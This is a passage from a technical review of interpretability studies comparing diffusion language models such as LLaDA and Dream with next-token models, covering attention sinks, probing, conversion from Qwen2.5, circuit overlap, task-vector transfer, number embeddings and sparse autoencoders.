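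Rulli and colleagues attribute the robustness to bidirectional attention and to the order of generation, since a diffusion model can postpone words it predicts with low confidence. Dream's results are consistent with this explanation. Dream resembled the next-token model it came from in the layer-skipping test, but here it resembles LLaDA, which also has both properties. Running the same test on Qwen2.5 would show whether the conversion to diffusion reduced Dream's dependence on sinks, or whether Qwen2.5 was already less fragile than Llama.

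Sinks may serve the same purpose in diffusion and next-token models. *One Token Is Enough* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured value vectors, which determine what a token contributes to the positions that attend to it. In LLaDA, these vectors averaged 2.4 in length for sinks and 7.6 for other tokens, so attending to a sink adds little to a representation. Earlier researchers had found the same in next-token models.

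Zhang and colleagues also gave diffusion models an extra token as a fixed sink. All positions could attend to it, but it could attend only to itself, so it contained no information about the text. In a 500-million-parameter model trained from scratch, this raised scores on seven of eight tests, for example from 31.6 to 40.4 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. In a model that started from Qwen2.5, forcing the token's value vector to zero worked about equally well. Diffusion models thus seem to need somewhere to put unused attention, as next-token models do, though their sinks appear in different places.

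### Probes during denoising

Probes can test what the vectors contain. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) had LLaDA fill in short Wikipedia passages with 40% of their tokens masked. Lu trained linear probes on the last-layer vectors at the masked positions, taken at each of 32 generation steps, and repeated the experiment three times.

| Property of the hidden word | Accuracy at the first step | Accuracy at the last step |
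|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Broad semantic category | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| The exact word | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu concludes that LLaDA's vectors reveal a word's general type earlier and more reliably than its identity. There is little support for "earlier", because all three accuracies were almost flat. Part-of-speech accuracy, for instance, rose by less than the standard deviation between runs, which was over 3 points. Most of what the probes could find was already present at the first step, when the model had only the visible words to work from.

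The gap between accuracy on word type and on the exact word is also partly due to the probe. It chose among about 3,400 words after training on roughly 9,400 masked positions, or fewer than three examples per word, and a third of the test words never appeared in its training data. LLaDA's own output layer does much better with the same vectors. In one run, its first-step predictions that never changed afterwards were right 62% of the time. These were probably the easier words, but the probe's 15% accuracy clearly underestimates how much information the vectors contain about the hidden word.

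The predictions themselves do show some order. On average, LLaDA's predictions settled after 3.4 steps for numbers, 4.1 for nouns, 4.5 for verbs, and about 5 for function words and punctuation. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that the timing varies between diffusion models. Topic formed in the first 2% of generation in one small model and in the final quarter in Dream.

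The share of the text that is masked also affects what can be decoded from the model's vectors. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) probed LLaDA's vectors at masked positions with 10%, 50% and 90% of the tokens hidden. Simple lexical properties of the hidden token were much easier to decode when little of the text was hidden. Any model that predicts words from context should show this pattern, because more visible words narrow down what the hidden word could be.

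None of these probing experiments included a next-token model, so they can't show which of LLaDA's features depend on diffusion training. A fair control would give a diffusion model and a next-token model only the beginning of a text and probe the vectors they use to predict the next word, since in theory a linear map relates these vectors in ideal models. Conzelmann and colleagues' pair of small models would suit this test because both were trained on the same text.

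## Diffusion models converted from next-token models

Training a large diffusion model from random weights takes a lot of compute, so developers often convert a finished next-token model instead. Conversion also gives researchers a more controlled comparison than LLaDA and Llama do. Dream has the same layers and vocabulary as Qwen2.5, the model it started from, so any difference between the two must come from Dream's later training. Similarities, however, may be left over from Qwen2.5. The comparison can therefore show what remains after a change of objective, but not what diffusion training would produce by itself.

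### The recipe

In *Don't Retrain—Align*, Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026) give a compact version of the usual recipe. They copy the weights of a next-token model, replace its causal attention mask with a bidirectional one, which adds no weights, and then train the copy on masked diffusion.

Like Ettin's switched decoders, the converted model predicts each masked token from the vector one position earlier. The next-token model already used that vector to predict the following token, so its output layer can keep doing so. But the mask symbol is new to the model, which has to learn during training to process text containing many masks.

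Every attention head in the converted model therefore has a counterpart in the original, and the two models' axes agree exactly before training moves the weights. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) measured this movement as the square root of the summed squared changes. The distance is 729 from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream, 23 from Qwen2.5 to its instruction-tuned version, and 1,877 from Qwen2.5 to Qwen2.5-Math, which had further next-token training on maths. Changing the objective can thus move the weights less than further training on the old objective does. The distance also depends on the amount of data and the learning rate, so it doesn't measure the effect of the objective.

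### Four tasks and an entropy gap

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) examined whether converted models still use the same parts of the network as their originals. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA on four tasks:

- Indirect object: complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
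- Later year: given that a film came out in 1975, name a later year in which it became popular.
- Infilling: restore a missing phrase, such as "fresh vegetables", in the middle of a sentence.
- Countdown: combine given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 8 and a target of 24, one answer is 6 * (8 − 4).

They sorted the tasks by how much the words after a token help to predict it. Entropy measures uncertainty: it is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. For a token $x_t$, the entropy gap is

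$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid \text{tokens before } t) - H(x_t \mid \text{all other tokens}).$$

Suppose a model has written "6 * (" and gives 8 and 4 a probability of one half each as the next number. Its entropy is 1 bit. Once "− 4)" is also visible, only 8 works, so the entropy falls to 0 and the gap between the two entropies is 1 bit. Kong and colleagues class a task as globally constrained if this gap is positive and as determined by the prefix otherwise. They found that infilling and Countdown were globally constrained and the other two tasks were determined by the prefix, whether the gap was computed from Dream's probabilities or LLaDA's.

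The distinction between these labels is less fundamental than it sounds. In the indirect-object task, the answer is the last token, so no tokens follow it and the gap should be zero whatever the task requires. In Countdown, the target and the numbers come before the equation, so a perfect solver could write a correct answer from left to right. Later tokens help partly because they show which of several correct equations was used. The gap may therefore reflect the answer's length and position as much as any need for planning.

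### Tracing the strongest connections

Each attention head and feed-forward layer adds its output to a running sum that later components take as input. One can therefore treat the network as a graph with an edge from every component to every later one. To find the edges that matter for a task, Kong and colleagues gave each model pairs of prompts with different correct answers, for example because the names were assigned differently.

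The direct test would be to replace the signal along one edge with its value from the altered prompt and record how much the score of the correct answer changes. With about 940,000 possible edges in a model of Qwen2.5-7B's shape, this would take far too long. Edge attribution estimates all the changes at once from gradients. If $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the two prompts, and $g_v$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the input of component $v$, the estimate for the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

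$$a_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)\cdot g_v.$$

A gradient describes only very small changes, so the method averages $g_v$ over several points between the two prompts.

For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the largest estimates. They compared the two models' sets using Jaccard overlap, the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in either. They calculated a centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by attribution. If layer 2 had 30% of the attribution and layer 22 had the other 70%, the centre would be at layer 16.

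The analysis used only examples that both models in a pair solved. For Qwen2.5 and Dream, this was 86% of the indirect-object examples but only 20% of the Countdown puzzles. Each depth column gives the next-token model's centre of gravity, then the diffusion model's.

| Task | Answer tokens, Qwen2.5/LLaMA-2 | Overlap, Qwen2.5 and Dream | Depth | Overlap, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
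| Indirect object | 1 / 1 | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 2 / 2 | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Infilling | 3 / 4 | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Countdown | 12 / 13 | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |

### Overlap does not sort the tasks

Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 324 of their 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task (an overlap of 0.193) and about 16 on Countdown. Two random sets would share about one, so 16 is still more than chance. The difference between the tasks fits the idea that conversion preserves the old computation where the prefix is enough and replaces it elsewhere. But infilling is a globally constrained task, and its overlap (0.225) is higher than that of the indirect-object task.

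Overlap between components fits the idea even less well. Kong and colleagues also compared the 100 components with the most attribution in each model. Qwen2.5 and Dream share about 19 of these on the indirect-object task and 17 on Countdown, compared with about 12 expected by chance. They share 60 on infilling and 68 on the later-year task.

The overlap also depends on how the prompt is altered. Swapping the roles of the two names in the indirect-object prompts doubled the overlap to 0.390, so the choice of prompt can matter as much as the choice of task.

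The paper's figures for Countdown also conflict without explanation. Its appendix lists the 30 strongest edges in Qwen2.5 and in Dream, and 12 edges appear on both lists. The overlap for the top 50 edges should then be at least 12/88, or 0.136, but the paper reports no overlap above 0.041 for any set size from 50 to 1,000. The lists may come from a different run. On the indirect-object task, the two lists share only three of their 30 edges, so by this count Dream reuses more of Qwen2.5's strongest connections on Countdown. Until someone resolves the conflict, the figure of 0.008 is weak evidence of a wholesale replacement.

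An ablation supports the idea that the converted model reuses some of the original model's edges on the indirect-object task. Removing the edges that both models share cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of other edges, chosen at random, left it at 92.4%. The shared edges clearly matter, but a random selection probably includes many edges with low attribution, so a better control would remove unshared edges with equally high attribution.

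### The shift to early layers

Depth separates the two groups better. In both pairs, the centre of gravity moves at least nine layers earlier on infilling and Countdown, at most six layers earlier on the later-year task, and slightly later on the indirect-object task. This pattern held across resampled prompts and with 50 to 1,000 edges kept.

However, one check undermines the infilling result. The main analysis averaged attribution over three denoising steps for Dream and put its centre at layer 3.8, but the centre was at 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four. With either setting, the shift from Qwen2.5 was only about three layers, less than on the later-year task. Kong and colleagues don't explain why the result differs so much with three steps. The only remaining large shift for Dream is on Countdown, which this check did not include.

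The shifts also correlate with the length of the answer, which ranges from one token to 12 or 13. Longer answers give the diffusion model more mask symbols, which it may need its early layers to process whether or not the task requires planning. Varying the number of steps doesn't test this, because the answer stays the same length. A long answer that the prefix fully determines, such as a copy of an earlier sentence, would be a better test.

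The centre of gravity can also shift without the computation moving. Of Dream's 30 strongest edges on Countdown, 14 are in layers 0 and 1, 16 are in layers 21 to 27, and none are near the centre of gravity at layer 4.8. Only two of Qwen2.5's strongest edges are in layers 0 and 1. Judging by these edges, Dream added early connections and kept many of the late ones, including direct connections from late feed-forward layers to the output.

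Kong and colleagues tested the early layers by setting selected components in layers 2–8 to zero while the diffusion model solved Countdown puzzles. Accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%, but control ablations of random dimensions or later layers left it at 89.4%. The diffusion model evidently depends on these early components. However, they don't report the same test on the next-token model, which might also fail without its early layers, so the result doesn't show that conversion created the dependence.

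### Specialised and diffuse components

Kong and colleagues also multiplied each important component's output by the model's output layer, a technique called the logit lens, to find which tokens the component favours. They conclude that next-token models have a few highly specialised components, while diffusion models spread the computation across more components. On the indirect-object task, for instance, name tokens stood out from other tokens much more strongly in Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 than in the converted models.

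On the later-year task, the evidence comes almost entirely from Qwen2.5. The average gap between a component's best and second-best token was 3.11 in Qwen2.5, 0.11 in LLaMA-2, 0.09 in Dream and 0.04 in DiffuLLaMA. LLaMA-2 is a next-token model, but its gap is much closer to those of the diffusion models than to Qwen2.5's. The pattern on infilling is similar. The gap also grows in proportion to the length of a component's output vector, so Dream's components could favour the same tokens as Qwen2.5's and have a smaller gap because their output vectors are shorter.

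### What changed along with the objective

Comparing paired models rules out the tokenizer, the number of layers and the starting weights as explanations, but it does not isolate the effect of the loss. Kong and colleagues caution that the objective, the way the model produces answers, the training data and the course of training all changed together, so they attribute their results to the conversion as a whole. The attention mask also changed.

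As with Dream's retrieval scores, there is no control in which Qwen2.5 is trained on the same extra data with its original next-token objective. Training two such controls with different random seeds would also show how much overlap and depth vary when the objective stays the same. Without them, it is unclear whether an overlap of 0.193 is low or typical after any long period of further training.

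### Tying the new representations to the old

Peng and colleagues tried to preserve the original representations deliberately. Their method, REPR-ALIGN, keeps a frozen copy of the next-token model. The frozen model reads the intact text under a causal mask while the diffusion model reads the masked version. A second term in the loss then rewards the diffusion model for matching the frozen model's vectors:

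$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{diff}} + \lambda\,\operatorname{mean}\big[1-\cos(h_{\text{diffusion}}, h_{\text{original}})\big].$$

The mean covers every layer and every position, and $\lambda$ is normally 10.

They converted Qwen3 models using about 50 billion tokens of mostly synthetic training data for code. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and measured pass@10, the percentage of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts. After 200,000 steps, alignment raised the score from 24.9 to 31.0 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and from 31.1 to 40.5 for one with 1.7 billion. They report that alignment made training up to four times faster.

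The gain at 0.6 billion amounts to ten problems. The aligned model was ahead throughout training, so chance is a less likely explanation, but the size of the gain is still uncertain. With $\lambda = 1$ the score was 22.6, below the 24.9 without alignment, and there is no obvious reason why weak alignment with the original model would lower the score.

These results show that a diffusion model can work well when its vectors are held close to those of a next-token model. Peng and colleagues suggest more broadly that linguistic representations are universal regardless of the order of generation, but they don't report how similar the vectors remain in a conversion without the alignment term. If the vectors stayed close to the originals without it, the term would already be near its minimum and adding it would make little difference. Its benefit therefore suggests, if anything, that ordinary conversion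 lets the representations drift.

The benefit may also come mainly from extra training signal rather than from preserving old features. The diffusion loss has targets only at hidden tokens, while the alignment term has one at every position. At a hidden position, the frozen model receives the original token as input and the diffusion model does not, so the frozen model's vector provides detailed information about the answer, which resembles distillation. Aligning to a different next-token model trained on the same text, after rotating its vectors to match, could help separate these explanations.

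Aligning only the lower third of the layers gave a score of 25.0, about the same as no alignment. Aligning only the middle third gave 31.1, and aligning only the upper third gave 31.7. One possible reason is that the lower layers stay close to the originals anyway, so the extra term has nothing to correct. Another is that drift in those layers does no harm. Measuring the cosine in an unaligned conversion would show which explanation is right.

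Freezing parts of the model gives more direct evidence of reuse. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, Peng and colleagues froze the token embeddings and every feed-forward layer at their original values, so most of the adaptation had to happen in attention. The score rose slightly, and training processed up to twice as many tokens per second. Feed-forward layers trained for next-token prediction can evidently work for diffusion unchanged. However, all the frozen runs also used alignment, which explicitly trained the attention layers to keep producing vectors similar to those the feed-forward layers originally received. The tests also covered only code, so it is unclear how far the result extends beyond it.

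### Adding next-token post-training to a diffusion model

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence that representations persist without such an incentive. They subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version. The difference, called a task vector, records what instruction tuning changed. They then added 0.9 times this difference to Dream's base model, with no further training:

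$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{Dream}} + 0.9\,(W_{\text{Qwen, tuned}} - W_{\text{Qwen, base}}).$$

They chose the factor using IFEval, a test of following instructions, and kept it for all the other tests.

| Test | Dream base | With Qwen's task vector | Dream's own instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 49.7 | 59.2 | 63.0 |
| IFBench (harder instructions) | 14.0 | 25.0 | 19.0 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 66.5 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
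| MATH-500 (maths) | 20.8 | 40.2 | 38.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 48.8 | 54.9 | 51.8 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 59.3 | 62.7 | 57.1 |

A weight change only works on inputs represented like those it was trained on. If instruction tuning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, it adds $\Delta W h$ to the layer's output for an input vector $h$. If conversion had rotated Dream's vectors into a new set of axes, $\Delta W$ would act on the wrong directions in $h$ and write its results along directions that later layers don't read correctly. The improvement therefore suggests that Dream still partly uses Qwen2.5's axes, even though its conversion had no alignment term to keep them in place.

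Feed-forward layers again appear important. In a separate test, removing the feed-forward part of the task vector lowered Dream's MATH-500 score from 40.8% to 30.4%, while removing the attention part left it unchanged.

The scores don't measure how much of the representation has survived. Instruction tuning may mainly teach a model to give complete answers in the expected format, which could depend on only a few directions in the representation. Formatting matters in these tests. Dream's base model scored 66.5% on GSM8K in the comparison above and 76.6% in another of the paper's experiments, presumably because the prompt or the scoring differed. Much of a 15-point gain could therefore come from formatting.

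Larger weight changes did not transfer. Qin and colleagues took the weight difference between Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5, which contains the effect of extensive further training on maths, and added it to Dream. At full strength, it reduced Dream's GSM8K score from 76.6% to zero. At 5% strength the score was 74.8%, and at 1% nothing changed. They suggest that an update this large reorganises the representations that the update relies on. Nobody seems to have tested whether it would transfer better to another next-token model descended from Qwen2.5, so the failure may not be specific to diffusion.

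Transfer in the opposite direction gave mixed results. When Qin and colleagues added Dream's instruction tuning to Qwen2.5, its GSM8K score fell from 62.5% to 56.0%, but its IFEval score rose from 40.5 to 46.7. Their explanation for the losses is that Dream inherited the weights that Qwen's tuning started from, whereas Dream's tuning may depend on changes that conversion introduced. This is plausible, though the gain on IFEval suggests that some of Dream's tuning still works in Qwen2.5.

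They also trained Qwen2.5 and Dream on the same 100,000 maths examples and found that the two weight changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.009. Yet when they applied each change to Dream, the resulting shifts in its last-layer vectors were much more alike than the weight changes themselves, and more alike than the shifts from random weight changes of the same size. Nearly perpendicular weight changes can therefore have similar effects. Some of the agreement here follows from the training data, because both updates should make the same answers more likely and the last layer determines the answers.

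### A CKA of 0.07 at layer 6

None of these studies measures CKA between a converted model and its original. An informal 2026 experiment comes closest, comparing SDAR-4B, a diffusion model made from Qwen3's base model, with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a next-token model trained further for reasoning. SDAR generates text in blocks, filling in each one by denoising.

| Layers | CKA |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.73–0.99 |
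| 6 | 0.07 |
| 7–15 | 0.10–0.21 |
| 16–33 | 0.22–0.30 |
| 34–35 | 0.64–0.75 |

The two models appear to share their early processing, separate abruptly at layer 6 and converge again near the output. However, SDAR was not converted from the comparison model, so the low similarity could come from Qwen's reasoning training as easily as from the conversion. Comparing both models with Qwen3's base model would help separate the two effects.

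The sudden fall also looks suspicious. A drop from 0.89 to 0.07 in one step requires a single layer to make a very large change in at least one of the models. The obvious suspect is a coordinate with extreme values, like the one that inflated similarity between LLaDA's layers. Such coordinates can also lower CKA. Take again the four points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If one model stretches the first axis fivefold and the other stretches the second axis fivefold, the CKA is

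$$\frac{2\cdot 5^2}{5^4+1} = \frac{50}{626} \approx 0.08,$$

although neither model has lost any information. Extreme values that appear at layer 6 and shrink again just before the output would also explain the recovery in the last two layers. Standardising the coordinates would again be the way to check.

Low values in the middle layers would be hard to interpret even without such a distortion. The values in layers 16 to 33 are about what the detour experiments suggest for the upper layers of two models that differ only in random seed, and the SDAR experiment has no seed baseline. It is also unclear how many texts the experiment used and whether SDAR read them intact or masked, both of which can change the score.

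The same experimenters tried to transfer Qwen's reasoning to SDAR by adding a task vector, and accuracy on GSM8K fell to zero in every configuration. They attributed this to the two models' fine-tuning updates being almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.001. But Qin and colleagues also compared nearly perpendicular updates, and their transfers worked, including one that moved Qwen3's reasoning training to a different diffusion model. The failed attempts reportedly included adding as little as 1% of the task vector, which should hardly affect a model. An error in the code or a mismatch between checkpoints is therefore a real possibility, and either could also have affected the CKA values.

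## Individual features: numbers and sparse autoencoder directions

CKA and weight transfer treat a layer as a whole, so they can't show which features a converted model keeps. To find out, researchers have to follow individual features from one model to another. Number representations are convenient for this because arithmetic defines exactly what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are more general because they can find features that nobody thought to test for.

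### Repeating patterns in number embeddings

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each of which is a single token in Llama 3's vocabulary. A token's input embedding is the same in every context, so there is no need to choose between masked and visible positions.

They put the embeddings in numerical order and used a Fourier transform to look for patterns that repeat at regular intervals. If $v(n)$ is the embedding of $n$ and there are $N$ numbers, the strength of a pattern with frequency $\nu$ is $\lVert F_\nu\rVert^2$, where

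$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} v(n)\,e^{-2\pi i \nu n}.$$

A pattern that repeats every ten numbers has a frequency of 1/10. If the strength at this frequency is much higher than at nearby frequencies, the embeddings have a Fourier spike at period 10.

Every model examined had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, including Transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as Mamba and xLSTM, and the fixed word vectors of GloVe and FastText. Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these spikes. Round numbers are especially common in text, which would produce such a pattern.

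A spike at period 10 suggests that a model represents a number's last digit, its remainder when divided by 10. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict the remainder from the embedding. They report the result as κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. With ten possible remainders, a κ of 85 means the probe is right about 87% of the time.

For this test, they trained their own models on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The Transformer scored 85, and Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent network, scored 78. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger pattern at period 10 than the Transformer did, but its probe did no better than guessing.

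### A spike without a readable remainder

Fu and colleagues explain the LSTM's result with a theorem, which states that a spike is necessary for the probe to work but not sufficient. A small example shows why it isn't sufficient. Give each number from 0 to 9 an embedding with a single coordinate,

$$v(n) = (n \bmod 2) + B\lfloor n/2\rfloor,$$

where $\lfloor n/2\rfloor$ is half of $n$, rounded down. If $B = 0.1$, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.4, so a cut-off at 0.7 separates them perfectly. If $B = 3$, the embeddings are 0, 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12 and 13. Even and odd numbers now alternate, and no cut-off gets more than six of the ten right.

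Yet the pattern at period 2 has the same strength in both cases. The Fourier transform at that period subtracts the embeddings of the odd numbers from those of the even numbers. The difference is −1 for each of the five pairs whatever $B$ is, so the strength is $(-5)^2/10 = 2.5$. In a larger example with 1,000 numbers and ten remainders, no linear classifier can exceed 10.9% accuracy, however strong the pattern is.

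A linear probe needs the groups to be far apart relative to the spread within each group, but the spike reflects only the distance between them. The LSTM's embeddings vary so much within each group that their best ratio of separation to spread was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

The other half of the theorem holds for logistic regression, the probe Fu and colleagues used, but not for every linear probe. If the embeddings have no pattern at a given period, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and they conclude that no linear probe can beat chance. Logistic regression can't, because its best fit to groups with equal averages is to ignore the embedding. But if 0, 2 and 4 have the embeddings −1, −1 and 2, while 1, 3 and 5 have 1, 1 and −2, a cut-off at 0 classifies four of the six numbers correctly, even though both averages are 0.

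### Data, attention, architecture and optimiser

Fu and colleagues next looked for the training conditions that make the remainder decodable. They retrained the Transformer several times, each time removing one kind of information about numbers:

| Training condition | κ for the remainder on division by 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
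| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| No numbers can interact | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped for a run of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

All ten models had nearly the same spikes, so the spikes require only how often each number appears. A readable remainder also depends on the surrounding words and nearby numbers.

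The rows on interacting numbers are the most relevant to comparisons of objectives. Fu and colleagues produced them by blocking attention between segments of the text while leaving the text unchanged. The model still predicted the next token, except at the segment boundaries. Blocking attention almost halved κ, so a feature can become much harder to decode even when the prediction target stays the same.

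The architecture and the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, also matter. These are the κ values for division by 10 with two optimisers, Muon and AdamW:

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | – | about 0 |

The Transformer beats Mamba-2 with one optimiser and loses to it with the other, so a 10-point gap between a masked and a next-token model could come from the training settings. The LSTM's failure also had a fairly simple cause, its lack of residual connections. When Fu and colleagues added them, κ rose to 39 for division by 10 and to 85 for division by 2.

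Transformers trained only on addition problems learned different number features depending on the tokenizer. When the tokenizer cut numbers into three-digit pieces, the remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly decodable. Such a model has to compute each piece of the answer as a remainder on division by 1,000. To add 123,456 and 789,812, for example, it has to compute 456 + 812 = 1,268, write 268 and carry 1. When a six-digit number was usually a single token, the model learned neither the spikes nor the remainders. Both models had the same task and the same loss, so the objective alone doesn't determine whether this feature appears.

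Their explanation doesn't account for the base-16 result. A model that adds in base 16 also computes remainders, which should help it tell odd numbers from even ones because 16 is even, but its probes stayed at chance. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16 having no coprime factors, unlike 10 or 15, but they don't test this explanation separately from the first.

### Which objectives the number study covers

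Fu and colleagues trained all their Transformers and recurrent networks by next-token prediction. In the addition experiments, the loss counted only the tokens of the answer. The only other objectives they tried on ordinary text came from two older kinds of word vectors. Word2vec, which learns from nearby words on both sides, had a κ of 29.3 for division by 10, and PPMI, which is calculated from counts of words that occur together, had 27.1. None of the models was a masked language model, an encoder-decoder or a diffusion model.

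The word vectors are weak evidence about the objective because they have no layers to combine distant context. Fu and colleagues note that the Transformer did better (45.0) even when no numbers could interact, and suggest that next-token training extracts more information about remainders. The Transformer's depth and optimiser could also explain the difference.

A masked or diffusion model trained on the same text would probably have the spikes, since they appear in everything from GloVe to the raw frequencies. It is not known whether remainders could be decoded from it. Conzelmann and colleagues' small next-token and diffusion models would be suitable for testing this, provided that their tokenizer keeps numbers whole. The models compared would also have to be the same size, since in released models, decoding the remainder on division by 3 is close to chance in GPT-2 (κ of −3.5), partly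 successful in Llama 3.2 1B (34.3) and almost perfect in Llama 3 8B (99.8).

There is little evidence that models use these features. During further training on addition, the Transformer first trained on the original text improved faster than the one first trained on text with randomly replaced numbers. But random replacement also removes all other information about numbers from the text, so the difference may be unrelated to remainders.

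### Sparse autoencoders on diffusion models

In DLM-Scope, Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3 8B for comparison. They used Top-K autoencoders, which keep the $K$ strongest features of each vector and set the rest to zero. For every model, they chose six layers and six values of $K$, and trained each autoencoder on 150 million tokens from the same collection of openly licensed text.

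The researchers masked a random share of each text for the diffusion models. If "The chef burned the soup" became "The □ burned □ soup", one autoencoder would learn only from the vectors at the two blanks, and another only from those at "The", "burned" and "soup".

They measured how well an autoencoder rebuilds a vector $x$ as $\hat{x}$ by the explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x\rVert^2}.$$

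In the paper's graphs, reconstruction improves for both diffusion models as more features are active. A moderate number of active features gives good reconstruction in early and middle layers, but deeper layers need more to reach the same quality.

However, this formula doesn't subtract the average vector, so a large constant coordinate can inflate the score, just as it can inflate a cosine. Conzelmann and colleagues found one very large coordinate in LLaDA's early layers, so a high score there is weak evidence that the features capture much about the text.

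Wang and colleagues also replaced a layer's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions while the model was running and measured the change in loss. This usually raised the loss in Qwen2.5 but sometimes lowered it in the early layers of Dream and LLaDA, which they present as a distinctive property of diffusion models. But in Dream, the loss fell when few features were active, which is when the autoencoder discards the most information. With more active features, the change generally shrank towards zero, as expected from a more accurate reconstruction. The lower loss therefore suggests that the early vectors contain something that worsens the model's predictions, not that the features describe these vectors especially well.

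To check whether the features are interpretable, they had a language model describe each one from the texts that activate it most strongly, then tested whether the description predicts which other texts activate it. In their published examples from Dream, the description was right for 100% of the test texts for a feature for the letters "ht", 93% for one for the Internet of Things, and only 29% for one for the letter "e".

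### Steering scores by depth

Wang and colleagues then steered the models by adding a feature's direction to their vectors while they continued neutral openings such as "Research suggests that". The concept gain measures how much more strongly the feature's concept appears in the resulting text. The overall score is

$$\text{concept gain} + 0.3 \times \text{relative fall in perplexity},$$

where perplexity is a measure of how improbable the text is, and a lower value usually indicates more fluent text. Each cell gives the concept gain, then the overall score, with 80 active features.

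| Layer | Qwen2.5 | Dream, visible positions | Dream, masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.12 | 0.13 / 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.20 / 0.01 | 0.22 / 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.26 / 0.16 | 0.35 / 0.24 |
| 27 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.33 / 0.38 | 0.29 / 0.29 |

Wang and colleagues write that the diffusion models typically score 2 to 10 times as high in deep layers. This fits LLaDA at layer 26, where the best score was 0.20, compared with 0.04 for LLaMA-3. It doesn't fit Dream at layer 23, where the ratio to Qwen2.5's score is 1.6. At layer 27, Qwen2.5's score is negative, so a ratio is meaningless. Up to layer 14, steering changes the concept by about the same amount in Dream and Qwen2.5. Dream scores higher in layers 1 to 10 because it loses less fluency.

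The procedure also favours diffusion models. Dream received the added direction at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, whereas Qwen2.5 received it during a single left-to-right pass. Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of fluency, because repetitive text can have low perplexity. The scores are evidence that the features can influence both kinds of model, but not that diffusion training produces clearer representations of concepts.

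### Separate dictionaries

Wang and colleagues trained every dictionary separately, so feature 37 in Dream has no particular relation to feature 37 in Qwen2.5. The study shows that each model has interpretable features, but not that the models share them. The same limit applies to the autoencoders Zhou and colleagues trained on Dream, LLaDA and two smaller diffusion models, MDLM and SEDD.

DLM-Scope comes closest to testing whether models share features when it compares two versions of Dream. An autoencoder trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version, except at layer 27. One could run the same test across objectives by inserting Qwen2.5's autoencoders into Dream. Wang and colleagues already have autoencoders for the same six layers of both models, and Qin and colleagues' weight transfers suggest that the two models still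 partly share their axes. Inserting the Qwen2.5 autoencoders into Qwen2.5-Math as well would show how much of any mismatch comes from further training alone.

A next-token model computes the features at a position once, and later words can't change them. In the diffusion model Dream, deep-layer features kept changing after the model had chosen a word, particularly when it filled in words starting with those it was most confident about. Matching features between the two models therefore requires choosing a denoising step as well as a position.

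### How many features match when the objective stays the same

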